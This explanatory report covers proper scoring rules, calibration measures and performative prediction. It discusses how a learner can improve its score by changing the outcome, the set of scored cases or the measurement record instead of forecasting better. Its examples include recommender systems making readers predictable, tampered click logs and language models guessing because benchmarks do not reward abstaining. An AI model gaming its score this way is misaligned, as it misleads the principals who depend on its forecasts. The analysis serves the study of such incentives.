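# Gaming the Scoring Rule: Why a Learner Rewarded for Accuracy May Change the Outcome Instead of Improving the Prediction

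## How forecasts are scored and when honesty pays

Weather services, doctors, economists and computer programs all state forecasts as probabilities. To tell good forecasts from bad, people usually wait for the outcome and then score each forecast for accuracy. An employer may keep the forecaster with the best record, and in machine learning the score determines how a program's internal settings change during training. A learner is any person or system whose forecasts adjust to earn a better score. This report uses "forecaster" where there is no training. The principal is whoever asks for the forecast, chooses how to score it and uses it.

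A program that picks articles for a news site might be scored on how accurately it predicts what readers will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that such a program can raise its accuracy score in two ways. It can get better at predicting what its readers will click, or it can change the readership until prediction becomes easy, for instance by running inflammatory articles that drive moderate readers away and leave people with stronger and more regular tastes. Krueger and colleagues would call changing a news site's readership a form of cheating, though they add that the designers specified only the goal and never ruled out this way of reaching it.

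### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and the observed outcome and returns a number. One of the oldest still in use comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no event, write 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss is the squared gap between that number and the forecast probability, so a 30% forecast of rain costs 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Lower is better. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared gap for "no rain", which makes his figures exactly double the modern ones.)

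The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who was certain gets 0 if right and minus infinity if wrong. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) defends the infinite penalty with the example of a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. The negative of the log score is a loss, known in machine learning as log loss or cross-entropy.

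In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters were gaming their scores. Under existing schemes, they often found it easier to analyse the scoring formula than the weather, so they reported something other than what they expected. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to do it.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to at least I. J. Good in 1952. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, but many reasonable-looking rules are not. Suppose a principal pays forecasters the probability they assigned to the actual outcome.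 This rewards them for overstating the probability of whatever they think likely. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of rain and reports p expects a payment of 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 − 0.4p, which is highest when p is zero.

### Error and irreducible uncertainty

To prove that honest reporting minimizes the expected Brier loss, let q be the true probability of the event and p the reported probability. The loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens, which has probability q, and p² if it doesn't, which has probability 1 − q.

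Expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The squared gap (p − q)² is the forecaster's error. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so with q fixed, an honest report is the unique best choice. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is irreducible uncertainty, the expected loss of even a perfect forecast. It does not depend on p, so changing the report cannot lower it.

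Brier's own worked example shows both parts. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would score 0.42 on his scale, or 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) on the modern one. Saying 20% every time would raise the modern score to 0.22, because the forecast would be 0.1 too low and the square of 0.1 is 0.01.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show that every proper loss splits in the same way, into a penalty for error and a residue of uncertainty. For log loss the residue is the entropy of the event. Here is what a perfect forecast should expect to lose under each rule:

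| True probability | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under both rules, the loss is largest for a coin flip and zero for a certainty. The losses for 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 would match those in the table, because both rules treat an event happening and not happening symmetrically. The losses also don't depend on whether the event is a recovery or a death.

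The two parts of the expected loss also differ in size. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) compares an error in the report with a change in the true probability. A report that misses the true probability by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected loss, whatever the true probability is. A rise in the true probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.07, even if the forecaster predicts it perfectly. Similarly, if the true probability is 0.3, correcting a report that is off by 0.1 reduces the expected loss by 0.01, while pushing the true probability down to 0.2 and reporting it honestly reduces the loss by 0.05. A forecaster who is already fairly accurate may therefore gain much more by influencing the outcome than by improving the forecast.

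The remaining loss is "irreducible" only for a given body of information, because a true probability always depends on what is known. More information can reduce the loss without anyone changing the world. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, the event happens 90% of the time in half of all cases and 10% of the time in the other half. A forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds of case apart says 50% throughout, which matches the overall frequency perfectly but loses 0.25 on average. A forecaster who can tell them apart says 90% or 10% and loses 0.09, so the missing information accounts for a loss of 0.16. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who has extra information and uses it optimally expects a better score. So let q stand for the probability given everything the learner knows.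 Learning more is then part of forecasting better, and once the learner's information is fixed, only a change in the world can lower q(1 − q).

An auditor who looks only at scores cannot tell whether a score fell from 0.25 to 0.09 because the forecaster learned to distinguish the two kinds of case or because every case became the 10% kind.

Statisticians know this mostly as a problem of fair comparison. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix up how predictable the situations were with how well the forecaster did. In Hoessly's simulations, a model whose every prediction was 0.1 too high had a median Brier loss of 0.064 in a population with mostly clear-cut risks, while a perfect model in a less predictable population had 0.168. Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast such as the historical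 frequency. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. Skill scores also don't cancel the effect of influence. Suppose an event has a historical frequency of 0.3, and a forecaster with no special insight pushes it down to 0.1 and reports 0.1. The forecaster's expected loss is now 0.09. The reference forecast is still 0.3, so its expected loss is 0.13, and the difference counts as skill.

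### The assumption that the forecast leaves the event alone

The two-line proof held q fixed while p varied. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in a 1956 paper on the value of information. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote it as "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (brackets theirs). They add that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, usually without mentioning it.

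In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled looking for a payment rule that would lead a weatherman to state what he actually believes. The client would pay him according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. A weatherman cannot affect the weather, so it was natural to assume that the forecaster has no influence on the outcome. McCarthy also considered a contractor whose actions fully determine how a business turns out. He did not suggest a scoring rule for the contractor, but conjectured that the only way to motivate him fully is to sell him the business.

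McCarthy's condition can fail in two ways. The forecaster may influence the event directly, like an employee who predicts whether a project will finish on time and also works on it. Or the forecaster may influence it only through the people who hear the forecast. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of heavy traffic, which sends drivers onto other roads. In that case q is a function of p, and the expected loss becomes (p − q(p))² + q(p)(1 − q(p)). Changing the report now changes both the error and the uncertainty. The report with the lowest expected loss need not be a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is correct once its own effect on the outcome is counted.

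Brier hoped for a score that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. A proper scoring rule achieves this for what a forecaster reports about an event no one can affect, but it guarantees nothing about the forecaster's actions.

### Routes to a better score

Without McCarthy's assumption, a learner can improve its score in four ways:

- It can make a better forecast, by gathering information or by correcting its errors.
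- It can change the outcome, as when a program shifts readers' tastes until their clicks become regular.
- It can change which forecasts get a score, as when unpredictable readers leave the site, or when a warning against some action means that nobody ever finds out what the action would have done.
- It can change the measurement, leaving the event as it was and altering the record from which the principal computes the score.

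Some invented numbers for the news site show how hard it is to tell from the score why it improved. Say half the readers click on a given article with probability 0.5 and half with probability 0.1, and the program already forecasts the correct probability for each reader. Its average Brier loss is 0.17, halfway between 0.25 for the first group and 0.09 for the second, and no better forecast is available. If the first group leaves, the loss falls to 0.09. It also falls to 0.09 if they stay but begin to click as rarely as the second group. And if the site's software stops recording the first group's clicks, the program can forecast zero for all of them and lower its average loss to 0.045, even though the readers behave exactly as before.

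Gaming the score in these ways only partly fits Goodhart's law, the adage named after the British economist Charles Goodhart that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the usual examples, the measure was always a stand-in for the real goal. A hospital that shortens patients' stays to meet a target may discharge them too early, because length of stay is not the same thing as good care. Tampering with the click record fits that pattern, but a program that makes its readers predictable and then predicts them really is accurate. A learner can game the Brier loss even when it measures accuracy perfectly, because the principal wanted accuracy about readers whom the program had left alone, and the formula does not include that condition.

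Sometimes a prediction should change the outcome. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and its predictions turn out false, as intended. A principal who scored that system on accuracy alone would penalise it for preventing collisions.

### Incentive, training and intention

A learner may not adopt a behaviour even if it would improve the score. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present when the behaviour would raise performance, which depends on the score and the environment. Whether the learner comes to follow the incentive depends on the training method. Some methods leave the incentive hidden because they give the learner no signal about the later effects of its forecasts. Even a learner that gets this signal may fail to act on it because of limited capacity, too little data or chance.

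These definitions don't require intention, which would be a further and much stronger claim. One of Krueger and colleagues' experiments uses a learner made of two adjustable numbers, to which it would be odd to attribute intention. Yet under certain training methods, it drifts towards the forecast that makes its environment less noisy and its future losses smaller.

Public argument about recommender systems tends to shift between these claims. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* describes algorithms that maximise clicks as changing users' preferences to make the users more predictable. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, called this a bold and surprising claim and asked what supported it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues,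 2022), a later academic paper that Russell co-authored, makes a more guarded claim. It argues that systems trained to do well over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift preferences so that users become easier to satisfy, which is close to, but not the same as, making them easier to predict. A system could have this incentive even if its users never changed.

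## How the choice of score changes what a learner reports

Suppose for now that the forecaster can't influence whether the event happens. It can still benefit from reporting something other than its true belief. Whether it does, and in which direction it would shift its report, depends on how the principal turns forecasts into scores and scores into rewards.

### Absolute error and risk aversion

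A principal who wants to keep things simple might use the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. This is the earlier scheme of paying forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome, turned into a loss, and it rewards the same overstatement. For a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports p, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4p, so the best report is 100%. Here is how that forecaster fares under absolute error and under the Brier loss:

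| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, adding one point to the forecast lowers the error if the event happens by as much as it raises it if the event doesn't. A forecaster who believes the event is 70% likely therefore expects every added point to help, and reports 100%. Under squared error, each further point lowers the error by less if the event happens and raises it by more if it doesn't, so the forecaster does best by reporting 70%. A principal who uses absolute error learns only which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely, since someone who believes 51% and someone who believes 99% both report 100%.

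Even the Brier loss keeps people honest only if they care only about their average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who tells an investor how likely a project is to succeed. The analyst is paid 100 minus 100 times the Brier loss and believes the chance of success is 75%. Reporting 75% earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% earns 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer the certain 75 and tell the investor that the chance is 50%.

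Liu and Saona show how an investor who knows how risk-averse the analyst is can adjust the payments to compensate. If she doesn't know, she needs a rule that keeps analysts honest at every level of risk aversion. In Liu and Saona's model, only two kinds of rule do this, leaving aside reports of complete certainty. One pays the same whatever the report. The other pays a fixed amount if the outcome the analyst called likelier occurs, and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. Under either rule, the analyst has no reason to distinguish 55% from 95%. Liu and Saona also mention earlier work that gets exact probabilities from risk-averse people by rewarding them with chances to win a fixed prize. The problem mainly concerns people, because a program whose training only raises its average score is not risk-averse.

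### Grading without credit for "I don't know"

Many examiners mark answers only as right or wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this practice helps explain why language models, the programs behind chatbots, confidently state falsehoods instead of admitting ignorance. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. They tried three times, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

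Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero. An answer with a chance c of being right therefore earns c points on average, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 1/365 of a point on average.

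Now let the examiner subtract k points for a wrong answer. The expected mark for answering becomes c − k(1 − c), which is positive only if c/(1 − c) is greater than k. An examiner who wants people to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold t should therefore set

Penalty for a wrong answer = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Even with the 1-point penalty, guessing a birthday at random loses 0.99 points on average.

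Some human exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers but not for blanks, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Most AI benchmarks don't. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a fabrication. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to penalise wrong answers and to state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could then adjust its caution to each threshold. If the threshold stays hidden, the scoring favours models that happen to be cautious to the right degree.

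Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a firm that compares AI models, already penalises wrong answers. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and leaves refusals out. This amounts to a threshold of 50%, since a model gains on average by answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to get right that it answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part.

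In the latest results, from autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at about 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, somewhat more than half of the 21% it did not get right. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor.

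The hallucination rate alone would be a poor target, because a model that declines every question gets a perfect 0%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, ranks third on this measure, at 8%. Accuracy alone has the opposite weakness, because a model loses nothing by guessing. In April the model with the highest accuracy, GPT-5.5, had a hallucination rate of 86%, according to Artificial Analysis. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes both measures in its main index, weighting accuracy at 10% and not hallucinating at 5%.

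High rates alone do not show that grading caused the guessing. Some wrong answers come from models that are confident and mistaken, and Kalai and colleagues explain why errors should appear even before grading begins. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn from text. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Isolating the effect of grading would require training copies of one model with and without the penalty. Kalai and colleagues' mathematical argument and survey of benchmarks establish that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it explains.

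### Calibration error

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they state. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups forecasts by stated probability and finds the gap between that probability and the observed frequency in each group. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. In the long run it leaves out irreducible uncertainty, so a forecaster who says 50% for every flip of a fair coin has an error of zero. Scoring a learner this way may therefore remove its incentive to make events more predictable.

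A forecaster can also get a calibration error close to zero by always reporting the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. In the earlier example of cases with chances of 90% and 10%, the forecaster who could not tell them apart and said 50% every time was perfectly calibrated.

On a finite sample, this strategy can even score better than honest forecasting. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If a forecaster always says 50%, their calibration error comes only from chance. It averages about 0.04 for 100 forecasts and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts. Honest forecasts would almost all be different, so each would form its own group, with an observed frequency of either 0 or 1. The honest forecaster's error is therefore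 at least a third, however many forecasts there are.

Analysts usually reduce this problem by sorting similar forecasts into bins, such as one for everything between 40% and 50%, but binning doesn't remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an honest forecaster whose forecasts fill m bins has a calibration error from chance alone roughly √m times that of someone who puts every forecast in one bin. With 100 bins, the honest forecaster's error is about ten times as large. The number of bins can also change which model looks better calibrated. When Lu and colleagues tested image classifiers, the relation between the standard calibration error and predictive quality reversed as they reduced the number of bins from 2,000 to 5.

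A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can use later forecasts to offset earlier errors. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which events come in blocks of three: a coin flip, then something that certainly won't happen, then something that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. The coin flips will rarely split exactly in half, so the honest forecaster's record will usually show some error.

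A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 50%. If the coin flip comes up 1, the forecaster says 50% again for the event that certainly won't happen. If it comes up 0, the forecaster says 50% for the event that certainly will. Half of the events given a 50% chance now happen, so the calibration error is zero. But the average Brier loss doubles from 0.083 to 0.167, because each block now contains two forecasts that lose 0.25 each, rather than one such forecast.

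Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if honest forecasts minimise its expected value, at least approximately. Of the measures they examined, only proper scoring rules were truthful, but these fail as calibration measures because the loss doesn't approach zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. For example, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin has a Brier loss of 0.25. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) also lists U-calibration, which concerns the decisions people base on forecasts, among the measures that aren't truthful.

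Three groups have since designed measures that do better:

| Measure | Approaches zero for a perfect forecaster | Rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Yes | No |
| Brier loss | No | Yes |
| Haghtalab and colleagues' measure | Yes | Within a constant factor |
| Hartline and colleagues' measure | Yes | Exactly, if all forecasts come before any outcome |
| Gokul and colleagues' measure | Yes | Almost exactly, even with feedback along the way |

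Haghtalab and colleagues compute the error on a random selection of the forecasts, so a strategic forecaster doesn't know which past errors will count and can't reliably cancel them.

Hartline and colleagues pick a random cut-off and divide the forecasts into those above it and those below. In each of the two bins they add up the differences between forecast and outcome and square the total. They add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of forecasts, and average over all possible cut-offs. If there are T forecasts and the true probabilities are q, the expected result has two parts:

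Expected error = miscalibration + (sum of all q(1 − q))/T²

Honest reporting brings the first part to zero, and no report can affect the second. Ordinary binned error doesn't guarantee this. Its weighting of bins makes the part due to chance grow with the number of bins, so forecasters can lower their error by using fewer bins.

The second part is again irreducible uncertainty, but much smaller. For 100 coin flips it is 0.0025, compared with an average Brier loss of 0.25. A learner that can influence events would still gain slightly by making them predictable. But the measure also hardly rewards knowledge, because a forecaster who gives every case the exact average of the true probabilities does as well as one who knows the probability of each.

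When outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can both make honesty exactly optimal and separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, using very unlucky histories. Suppose 20 coin flips are followed by 20 events that are certain to happen. About once in a million times, all 20 flips come up tails, so an honest forecaster has given heads a 50% chance 20 times without a single success. If the forecaster also says 50% for the 20 certain events, the record looks perfect, because 20 of the 40 events given a 50% chance happened. A measure that favours records that look calibrated will then favour these dishonest forecasts over honest ones.

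Such histories are so rare that the impossibility matters little in practice. Gokul and colleagues construct a measure that makes the relative advantage of lying shrink almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. The measure does not penalize a small amount of error that could be due to chance, and it adds a little Brier loss.

### Prizes for rank and early payment

A principal can choose a strictly proper score and still give learners a reason to misreport, depending on how rewards are tied to the score. Contests are a common example. Suppose 11 forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the lowest Brier loss takes the whole prize. If they all say 70%, they share it. A forecaster who says 71% while the others say 70% will beat them if the event happens, and so has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize. The others have the same reason to raise their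 forecasts, which can keep rising until everyone says 100%.

If all 11 forecasters give the same forecast, they tie whatever happens, and each gets an eleventh of the prize, or about 9%. If one of them switches to 0%, that forecaster takes the whole prize when the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. A forecaster who thinks the event is likely therefore has a reason to report that it is impossible. A longer contest leaves less to luck, but a forecaster who is behind near the end can only catch up by disagreeing with the leader.

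Hoga and Lehmann (2026) note in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that concern for reputation leads some forecasters to try to stand out from the crowd and others to move closer to it so as not to have the worst prediction. They mainly study impatience. Principals often reward forecasters as soon as a question is decided, and some questions can be decided early only if one particular outcome occurs.

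Their example is a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first game against Bob. Alice can win the series in the next game, but Bob can't. Say a forecaster values a reward after the second game 1 + r times as much as the same reward after the third. Let q be the probability that Alice wins the series and e the probability that she wins it in the second game. The forecaster does best by acting as if an early win were 1 + r times as likely as it is, which leads to a report of

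(q + er)/(1 + er)

If the players are evenly matched, q is 0.75 and e is 0.5. The best report is then 76% when r is 0.1 and 80% when r is 0.5. If the principal had asked whether Bob would win, the same impatience would lead the learner to report less than the honest forecast of 25%.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards reputation points soon after each question resolves. They compared questions with a fixed date, such as whether the winner of an Olympic final would break a record, with questions that could come true at any time before a deadline. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the others. The difference remained after they balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters' records on the two types of question. In their fitted model, events that happened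 30% of the time received an average forecast of 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if the event could come early.

They attribute the difference to impatience, but they could not observe what the forecasters believed. Their main argument against a mere bias is that forecasts were too low on a small set of questions about whether something would *not* happen. That is evidence against a general bias towards yes, but it doesn't rule out that people expect wars, resignations and breakthroughs sooner than they come, which would produce the same pattern.

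Impatience would also have to be very strong to explain the whole effect. Where forecasters said about 70% for fixed-date events, they said 79% for equally likely events that could come early. By the formula above, they would have to value points earned early at least 1.6 times as much as points earned at the deadline, even though the median forecast looked only 118 days ahead. The incentive still exists, and Hoga and Lehmann prefer to remedy it by settling every forecast on a date fixed in advance. However, the principal then has to wait, and forecasters have little reason to care if the date is distant.

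### Five proper rules in training

Under every strictly proper rule, a learner gets its best expected score by reporting its true beliefs. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it still matters which of these rules a principal uses to train a learner. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, a language model from OpenAI, under five strictly proper rules: the log, Brier and spherical scores, and two from the Beta family.

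The model read summaries of news articles from before a cut-off date and gave the probability of some later event, such as a candidate's victory in the Portuguese presidential runoff of February 2026. There were 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions, all with known answers. For each training question the model wrote eight forecasts, and the training made it more likely to produce those that scored above the average of the eight. On the test questions, the results were as follows (lower is better for both losses, and a token is a word or part of a word):

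| Training rule | Brier loss | Calibration error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 663 |

Every trained model did better than the untrained one on both losses. The first four models have similar Brier losses, but their calibration errors vary more, and the Beta(8,8) model is hardly better calibrated than the untrained one. Calibration error alone is a poor guide to quality. A program that answered every question with 27%, the frequency of "yes" in the training set, would have a calibration error of 0.015, lower than any model's in the table, but a Brier loss of 0.204, higher than any model's.

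The threshold used in grading helps explain how rules with the same ideal answer can lead learners to different habits. Suppose there is a separate bet on the event for every threshold t between 0 and 1. Forecasters who report more than t take the bet, gaining 1 − t if the event happens and losing t if it doesn't. These are the earlier exam marks multiplied by 1 − t. Forecasters do best on average by taking every bet whose threshold is below their true probability and refusing the rest, so an honest report is best under any mixture of the bets.

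Weighting all thresholds equally gives the Brier score, apart from a constant factor and a term that doesn't depend on the report. The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. A Beta(2,8) weighting emphasises low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) concentrates on those near 0.5.

The weights determine how much each error adds to the expected loss. Under the Brier loss, reporting 20% when the true probability is 10% adds 0.01, and so does reporting 60% when the true probability is 50%. Under log loss, the first error adds 0.037 and the second adds 0.020. Under Beta(8,8), the second error adds more than forty times as much as the first.

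With unlimited data and training, a learner could find the honest report under any of these rules. In a short training run, it will mostly correct the mistakes the rule penalizes most. Only 27% of the events in the training set happened, so a good forecaster would often give low probabilities, where Beta(8,8) provides very little correction. This may be why the Beta(8,8) model was so poorly calibrated, though Turtel and colleagues did not test this directly.

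According to estimates from a statistical model of where each improvement in Brier loss came from, the Brier-trained model gained more than the log-trained one from picking up relevant information (3.7% of the untrained model's loss against 1.3%). The log-trained model gained more from making its forecasts less erratic (2.6% against 0.4%). A principal who averages many forecasts might prefer the Brier-trained model, since averaging removes much of the noise. Someone who acts on a single forecast may care more about consistency.

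The table comes from one training run per rule, so these differences should be read with caution. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three runs each, and the Brier-trained model no longer had the lower Brier loss. It averaged 0.1662, against 0.1651 for the log-trained model. Two runs under the Brier rule differed by 0.0047, more than the whole spread among the first four rules in the table. The log-trained model was still better calibrated on average (0.043 against 0.066), and the contrast between information and noise also remained. The other three rules had no repeat runs.

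Turtel and colleagues also used the same training settings for every rule, though each might have done better with its own. The Beta(8,8) model's answers were about seven times as long as the spherical model's, so the experiment compares different amounts of computation as well as different rules.

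## When the forecast changes the outcome

All five rules reward honesty as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event, but many forecasts do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) collects examples from banking and medicine. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Doctors who see a forecast of almost certain death may withdraw life-saving treatment. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely. A hospital that expects a discharged patient to return within weeks may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

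Computer scientists call such forecasts performative. To study them, they replace the fixed true probability q with a function f, which gives the true probability that results from each possible published forecast:

q = f(p)

f is flat for tomorrow's weather, rises with p for the bank loan, and falls with p for the readmission. The slope of f is the forecaster's influence, written α. If α is 0.3, raising the forecast by ten percentage points makes the event three percentage points more likely.

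### Fixed points

A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p. People also call this a self-fulfilling forecast, although the name is slightly imprecise, because a correct forecast of an eclipse is also a fixed point even though it has no effect on the eclipse.

Social scientists once doubted that fixed points exist in general. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this doubt to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered with a theorem from topology. For a yes-or-no event, f can be drawn as a curve from the left side of a square to the right, with the forecast along the bottom and the true probability up the side. If the curve is unbroken, it must meet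 the diagonal, where the forecast equals the true probability.

When the probability of an outcome jumps as the forecast changes, it may never equal the forecast. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak exceeds 50%. In their example, distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise be certain. Any forecast up to 50% therefore makes the true probability 100%, and any higher forecast makes it 0%, so no forecast is correct.

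The forecaster in this example can still choose the forecast with the best expected score, counting the forecast's effect on the outcome. This score-maximising forecast, which the technical literature calls "performatively optimal", is exactly 50% under the Brier loss. The officials then do nothing, the outbreak comes, and the forecaster's loss is 0.25, which is lower than for any other forecast.

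Perdomo proves that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can get close to calibration even when f jumps. In the Covid case, the forecaster could toss a coin between 50% and 51%. The officials act only on the 51%, so an outbreak follows every 50% forecast and no 51% forecast. Each number taken separately is as wrong as it could be, but outbreaks follow half of the forecasts overall, so anyone who groups the two numbers together sees a good record.

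### An event with a 30% chance

Most of what follows can be seen in one example. Suppose an event would have a 30% chance if nobody published a forecast, and that a published forecast pulls the true probability three tenths of the way towards itself. Then

q = 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3p = 0.21 + 0.3p

The only fixed point is 30%. A forecaster who reports 30% is right and has an expected Brier loss of 0.21.

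Now let the forecaster report 15%. The true probability falls to 25.5%, so the report is 10.5 points too low. Yet the expected loss is 0.201, lower than for the honest report. Splitting the loss into its two parts shows why:

| Report | True probability | Error | Irreducible uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 25% | 28.5% | 0.001 | 0.204 | 0.205 |
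| 15% | 25.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 5% | 22.5% | 0.031 | 0.174 | 0.205 |
| 0% | 21% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

Lowering the forecast from 30% to 15% adds 0.011 of error and removes 0.020 of uncertainty. Below 15%, the error added by each further point exceeds the uncertainty removed. At 0%, the total error added equals the total uncertainty removed, so the forecaster scores the same as an honest one.

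The rule barely penalizes a small departure from an honest forecast, because it squares the error. A forecaster who says 29% instead of 30% brings the true probability down to 29.7%. The report is then off by 0.7 percentage points, which adds 0.00005 to the loss, while the uncertainty falls by 0.0012, about 25 times as much. Any rule that penalizes small errors only slightly has this weakness, and that includes every smooth proper rule.

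The total gain is small, however. A saving of 0.009 is about 4% of the loss from honest reporting, and individual scores vary by far more than that. Someone who didn't know f and tried both reports would need more than 6,000 scored forecasts of each kind before the difference in average loss reached twice its standard error. A forecaster who knows f can calculate the better report without trying either.

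### The forecaster's stake

The best report for other cases comes from the same formula. The expected Brier loss is p² − 2pq + q, where q now depends on p. If the forecaster raises the report slightly, the loss changes at the rate

2(p − q) + α(1 − 2p)

The first term is the ordinary reward for accuracy, which draws the report towards the true probability. The second term is new and multiplies the forecaster's influence by 1 − 2p, the difference between the loss if the event happens, (1 − p)², and the loss if it doesn't, p². One can think of this difference as the forecaster's stake in the outcome. A forecaster who has reported 30% has a stake of 0.4 and would rather the event didn't happen. The stake is zero only when the report is 50%.

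At the best report, unless it is 0% or 100%, the two terms cancel:

q − p = α(1/2 − p)

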